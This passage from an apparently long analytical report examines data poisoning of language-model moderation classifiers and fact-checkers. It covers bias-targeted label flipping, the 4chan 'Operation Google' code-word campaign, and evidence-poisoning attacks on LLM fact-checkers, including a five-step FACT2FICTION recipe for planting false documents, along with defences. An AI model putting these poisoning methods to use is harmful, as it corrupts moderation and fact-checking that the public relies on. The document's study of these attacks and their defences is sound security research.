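| Comments, BERT with bias reduction | 72.7 | 64.9 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| Tweets, BERT | 89.0 | 83.8 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Tweets, HateBERT | 89.6 | 83.9 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Tweets, BERT with bias reduction | 87.3 | 75.2 | 10.8 | 19.2 |

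The attack hurt the model with bias reduction most, which suggests that such methods may be a poor defence. For the other two models, the fairness gap on the comments grew only slightly, by less than one point. The models were also weak to begin with. Only 27.4% of the comments were abusive, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been right 72.6% of the time, about as often as two of the three clean models.

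Liang and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to detect because human checks cost too much and an owner is unlikely to run a grammar checker without already knowing about the attack. But the attack lowered overall accuracy by 5 to 12 points, which an owner would notice by comparing the new classifier with the old one. The group attacks on film reviews lowered overall accuracy by well under one point.

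It is also hard to tell how much of the damage came from the trigger, because Liang and colleagues don't make clear whether the test comments contained it. They suggest that in this kind of attack the trigger acts as noise that strengthens the skew against the group, which would fit a test on comments without the trigger. If the test comments didn't contain it, the wrong labels may have caused much of the damage, and the natural comparison is the same label flipping without the trigger. FABLE did more damage in nearly every case than an older attack that only changes labels, but that attack also picked its comments differently, so the trigger may not explain the difference.

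In another experiment, poisoning harmless comments from the minority group produced a flagging gap of 11.2 points between the groups, while poisoning abusive comments from the majority group, so that the classifier learned to accept them, produced a gap of 9.1 points. A platform that saw only the gap couldn't tell whether its classifier had become too harsh on the minority group or too lenient on the majority group.

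### Operation Google

In September 2016, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, was promoting AI tools against online harassment. Users of the message board 4chan responded with "Operation Google", a plan to replace racial and religious slurs with the names of companies and products, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. According to Kantrowitz's *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, the aim was to make Google filter out its own name. Some participants cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay as proof that people could manipulate an AI. Couts stresses in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* that the code was never meant to be secret, since the plan depended on Google's tools learning what the words stood for.

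The plan was therefore data poisoning aimed at harmless posts that mention Google. It didn't require wrong labels, because a post that uses "Google" as a slur is hateful, and a rater who understood it would label it that way. The focused attack on SpamBayes likewise used messages that really were spam.

People mostly used the code words to get racist posts past moderation on Twitter, and *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (2017) treats them purely as a way of avoiding detection. There is no public evidence that any Google model changed. Couts predicted at the time that the poisoning attempt would fail because Google Search didn't use the tools and because the tools could tell racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones. The second reason was a guess about a system still in development, but the 2017 study supports it, since its classifier could largely separate the two uses.

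The campaign was also tiny compared with ordinary talk about Google. On 4chan's politics board, the word "Google" appeared at more than five times its usual rate on the first day, but the burst ended within four days. In a 1% sample of public tweets, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of about 3 million on its busiest day, which suggests roughly 500 on all of Twitter. The hashtags were only part of the campaign, but even many times 500 tweets would have been a negligible poisoning ratio among posts that mention Google. A name that people rarely mention would have been much more vulnerable.

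Some moderation methods learn new slurs from how people use words. Ali and colleagues look for words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with those of known slurs, then have people check the results. The checkers rejected 36% of the proposed words. The researchers also removed "India", which came from an existing collection of slurs, from their starting list because the method would otherwise have proposed the names of other countries. Without the human check, ordinary words could end up on the list even without deliberate poisoning.

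### False reports and trained models

There appears to be no documented case in which coordinated false reports changed what a moderation classifier had learned. The Gmail campaigns come closest, but Bursztein describes them as attempts and doesn't say whether any changed the filter.

Other campaigns targeted ratings or accounts directly. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the rankings in two app stores. In 2026, extortionists sent false copyright claims against large Instagram accounts and demanded money to withdraw them. PetaPixel's *Scammers Are Extorting Instagram Users With Bogus Copyright Strikes* (2026) describes the owner of a history page who paid $50 to get the account back and immediately received more claims. Instagram temporarily removes accounts after repeated claims, so the extortionists didn't need to change a model. If poisoning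 through reports is rare, it may be because attackers who can get an account suspended at once have little reason to wait for the next training run.

The lack of documented cases is fairly weak evidence that platforms' classifiers haven't been poisoned, because outsiders can't inspect the labels. El HuffPost's *La IA de Meta borró miles de cuentas por error* (2026) describes people whom Instagram banned over child abuse material that they say they never posted, and a petition with more than 66,000 signatures against wrongful bans. The article attributes the bans to mistakes by automated moderation and gives no sign of poisoned data, but people banned by a poisoned classifier would see much the same thing.

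### What platforms disclose about protecting their labels

Platforms say more about testing their models than about protecting their training labels. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta writes that it compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers, requires it to meet accuracy targets, and watches for unexpected changes after launch. These checks could reveal an attack on a group of similar texts if Meta scores that group separately and the reviewers in the comparison didn't supply the bad labels. Meta doesn't say how finely it divides the results. El HuffPost quotes Meta's claim that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people, but a model can reach an average like that and still misjudge a poisoned group.

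Meta's and YouTube's descriptions of how they review content don't mention a limit on how many training examples can come from one reviewer or one reporting account. Both may well have such limits but not publish them, since the details would help an attacker. Bursztein's advice is more specific, but it dates from 2018 and may not match what Google does now. He recommends capping the number of examples from each user, or giving each further example less weight, and never penalising anyone based on user feedback alone. Before launch, a new classifier should pass a test on a carefully chosen "golden" dataset and run silently beside the old one on the same traffic.

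Like any fixed test, the golden dataset can reveal the attack only if somebody thought to include the targeted group. Comparing the classifier's verdicts before and after retraining needs no labels. Suppose the platform runs both versions on a million posts, 1% of them about garlic, and retraining normally changes the verdict on 2% of posts. If poison has lowered accuracy on garlic posts by 60 points, about 6,000 of them get a new verdict, as do about 20,000 other posts. Garlic posts then make up nearly a quarter of the changed verdicts. A new policy on health claims could cause the same pattern, so somebody would still have to read a sample of the posts whose verdicts changed.

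## What this means for automated fact-checking

A moderation classifier judges a post from its text alone. Many automated fact-checkers also look up evidence, so an attacker can corrupt either the training labels or the evidence.

### The stages of a fact-checker

The first stage picks out claims worth checking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes these as claims that can be verified and might do harm if false. A classifier typically learns to pick them out by training on labelled examples. If an attacker got every version of a claim labelled "not worth checking", the claim would never receive a verdict, so there would be no wrong verdict for anyone to challenge.

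Many systems then compare the claim with earlier fact-checks, because popular falsehoods are often repeated. They compute the claim's embedding and look for a published fact-check with a similar embedding. Developers can train the matching model on pairs of texts labelled as making the same claim or different claims. Wrong labels on those pairs could cause the model to treat a reworded claim as new.

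If there is no match, the system searches for evidence, and part of this search may not need labels. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) tested three systems that used a hand-written rule to find Wikipedia articles based on the names in a claim. A trained model then ranked the sentences in those articles.

Finally, a verdict model reads the claim together with the evidence. FEVER, the best-known benchmark for this task, has 185,445 claims labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", about 145,000 of them for training. The verdict stage is the most obvious target for wrong labels. Some systems also write an explanation of the verdict.

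Fake-news detectors classify the text itself without searching for evidence. They are therefore ordinary text classifiers, and wrong labels in their training data can affect them directly.

### Claim families

People retell a claim in their own words, so a single falsehood soon exists in hundreds of versions. An automated fact-checker should give them all the same verdict, which makes them a natural target group for data poisoning.

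Developers want a model that treats rewordings of a claim alike, but such a model would probably also extend a wrong label from some versions to the others. Current models recognise rewordings imperfectly. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which rephrasing FEVER claims in conversational English cut one search method's recall, the share of the relevant articles it found, from 90% to 72.2%. If a model doesn't recognise a rewording, the poison probably won't affect how it classifies that rewording.

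If a platform labels its training posts by matching them to published fact-checks and copying the verdicts, one mistaken entry in the fact-check database would mislabel every matching post. None of those posts would have a correct label to offset the error.

An outsider would find it hard to plant a poisoned entry in the training data if the verdicts come from professionals. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020), for example, describes a dataset whose claims come from fact-checking and news websites. But Liu and colleagues note that Meta has moved from professional fact-checkers to a community system. If a platform took training labels from notes that users write and rate, a coordinated group could plant poisoned entries.

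### Steering a detector that keeps learning

*Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) considers a detector that regularly updates on new posts. The attacker wants the detector to label one true story false but can't edit the story, perhaps because a newspaper published it. The attacker therefore adds mislabelled examples to the data for the next update, whereas rewording attacks on credibility classifiers change the target text until the classifier accepts it.

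The experiment used numbers instead of news. Siciliano and colleagues took 10,000 values of x between 0 and 1, with one category below 0.5 and the other above. They trained two logistic regressions, in which p is the probability that an item is fake:

linear: ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x

quadratic: ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

One attack took examples that the model classified with great confidence and added them with the opposite label. The other added copies of the target with the opposite label. The first attack needed fewer poisoned examples to make the linear model misjudge the target. The quadratic model resisted that attack but was more vulnerable to mislabelled copies.

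The shapes of the two formulas explain the difference. Confidently classified examples lie far from 0.5, and wrong labels there shift the linear model's whole boundary toward them, past the target. The quadratic model can curve, so it can fit those wrong labels and still judge the target correctly. It cannot do both when the poison consists of copies of the target. This is consistent with local dependence, since the more flexible model responds mainly to poison close to the target.

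The attack on the linear model would probably be easy to notice. If the values are spread evenly and the target is at 0.4, the boundary has to move from 0.5 to below 0.4, which changes the verdict on a tenth of all items. Siciliano and colleagues measured how much poison it took to flip the target, but not how many other verdicts changed.

The position paper describes its findings as initial and leaves tests on real news collections for later. It is therefore useful for describing the threat, but it can't show how much poison a real news detector would withstand. The later attack on single misogynistic comments comes closer to such a test, because it used real text and also left the target unedited.

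### False evidence instead of false labels

Many current fact-checking systems rely on a large language model that searches for evidence. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that ask a model for a verdict, supply it with search results, or divide the checking among several models. It also lists detectors fine-tuned on labelled examples, and label flipping could still affect these detectors. Evidence poisoning, which means planting false documents where the system looks things up, is the easier attack against a model that is prompted but not fine-tuned.

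Du and colleagues tried this on FEVER. They used Grover, a 2019 program that writes imitation news articles, to generate ten false articles for each claim. This added about a million passages to a Wikipedia collection of 5.4 million. They tested only claims that were refuted or lacked evidence, because they wanted the systems to call these claims supported. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| System | Original evidence | At most one false sentence retrieved | No limit on false sentences |
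| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CorefBERT | 73.1 | 34.8 | 28.6 |
| KGAT | 70.8 | 34.1 | 29.0 |
| MLA | 75.9 | 60.9 | 51.9 |

Accuracy fell most on claims with no real evidence for or against them. CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 72% to 18% on these claims and from 74% to 40% on refuted ones. A recent rumour is in a similar position, because the planted documents may be the only ones about it.

Du and colleagues didn't retrain any of the systems. If the owner deleted the false articles, accuracy would return to its old level at once. But a classifier trained on wrong labels keeps making the same errors until someone finds the mislabeled examples and retrains it.

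The systems in that experiment are now old. Newer ones break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each, so a false document about the claim as a whole may never turn up. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACT2FICTION*, designed an attack for these systems. It uses a language model to carry out the following steps:

1. Submit the claim to the fact-checker and read the verdict and explanation.
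2. Split the claim into as many as ten questions, as the fact-checker would.
3. Plan a false answer to each question that contradicts the explanation.
4. Assign more false documents to the questions that mattered most in the explanation.
5. Write the documents and begin each with a search query the fact-checker is likely to use.

One example is the claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening. The fact-checker rejected the claim because the bill protects people's right to grow their own food. The planned answer was that strict registration rules severely limit personal gardening, which directly counters that reason.

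He et al. tested a new attack on two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, using real claims that each system had judged correctly. Each claim had its own collection of documents, averaging about 823. Adding 1% more, or about eight short false documents, reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46.0% of InFact's. An older attack, PoisonedRAG, reversed 33.5% and 35.8%. When the new attack added 8% more documents, it reversed 63.6% and 59.9%.

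A small number of documents can have this effect because the system reads only what its searches return. At the 1% level, false documents made up 65% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved, but only 25% of InFact's. The share of false material in the whole collection matters little, as with the poisoning ratio.

The attack also worked on other wordings of a claim. When He and colleagues planted documents for one version and had both systems check a paraphrase, the success rate fell only to 39.4% on each. The attack didn't require any model to learn something wrong about the claim family. A paraphrase presumably leads to much the same searches, which return the same false documents. Evidence poisoning may therefore affect a claim family more reliably than wrong labels do.

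The explanations helped the attacker decide how to divide the planted documents among the questions. When the attacker spread them evenly instead, success on InFact at the 1% level fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. At the 8% level the difference was only three points, so hiding explanations would help mainly against an attacker who can plant few documents. It would also keep honest users from seeing the reasons for a verdict.

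The experiment placed the false documents directly in the collection. A real attacker would have to publish them and get a search engine to return them, which is probably harder for a widely reported claim than for an obscure one. The experiment also ran the fact-checkers on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

Newer models are still vulnerable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave GPT-5.4 three documents about each of 638 claims and asked for one of six verdicts, ranging from true to false and including uncertain. It chose the exact verdict 50.2% of the time. They then replaced one or more of the documents with real ones whose key facts they had altered. Accuracy fell to 38.7% with one altered document, 33.2% with two and 18.2% with three. STEEL, a method that assesses the evidence in several steps, scored 53.9% with no altered documents but only 6.3% with three. More elaborate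 checking of the same documents therefore doesn't necessarily help.

Checking training labels won't reveal this attack, but reading the documents behind a suspicious verdict may. Automatic filters help somewhat. He et al. grouped the retrieved documents by embedding and removed the most tightly clustered ones, which cut their attack's success rate to about 26% on both systems.

### Whether wrong labels could flip a whole claim family

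No published experiment appears to flip the training labels of a whole family of similar claims in a fact-checker that reads evidence. Liu and colleagues surveyed 53 attacks, none of which corrupts training labels. Of these, 38 change the claim, 13 change the evidence and two construct misleading pairs of claim and evidence. But the survey leaves out fake-news detectors, where a label-flipping attack would be easiest. Wei and colleagues mention poisoned training data for rumour detectors, but the backdoors they describe lie in how posts spread.

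Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) ran the closest experiment on an evidence-based system in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*. They poisoned the training evidence but left the labels unchanged. For every training claim, they had a language model write five misleading sentences, such as fabricated support for a false claim. They then trained a verdict model on the poisoned evidence, tested it with clean evidence, and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

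On a dataset with six possible verdicts, F1 fell by about half, from 0.27 to 0.14 with one search method and to 0.13 with another. On a dataset with three verdicts, it fell by only about 7%. The model had presumably learned to give little weight to supporting evidence, because it was trained on claims labelled false despite convincing support. Even without the attack, the model performed poorly on the six-verdict dataset.

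The defence kept the 10 least suspicious of every 20 retrieved sentences. This removed 70–86% of the false sentences, whereas discarding half at random would have removed 50%. It recovered about three quarters of the lost F1 on the six-verdict data. The attacker didn't know about the filter, and one who did could write sentences designed to pass it.

A reviewer who checked every label in that training set would find no errors. But Qazi and colleagues attacked all the claims at once, so their results don't show whether poisoning the evidence for one family of claims would make the model misjudge only that family.

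The risk to groups of reworded claims is inferred mainly from attacks on classifiers of film reviews and comments. The inference is fairly strong for fake-news detectors that judge text alone, because they use the same kinds of model and learn from the same kinds of label. Song and colleagues' attack on clusters of COVID-19 claims also supports the inference, although their attacker controlled the training. How much damage to expect is much less certain, because it may be harder to make a classifier misjudge rewordings of a claim than comments that name a religion.

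For a verdict model that reads evidence, the inference is weaker, because good evidence could contradict what the model learned from the wrong labels. But some verdict models seem to rely too little on evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a test of models trained on FEVER, where phrases such as "did not" tend to go with particular labels. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, to below 60%, on new pairs of claims and evidence in which the wording no longer predicted the label. A model that relies on such phrases could plausibly learn to label one claim "supported" whatever the evidence. Testing this would require little more than an existing benchmark, a few hundred reworded claims and the label-flipping method already used on film reviews.
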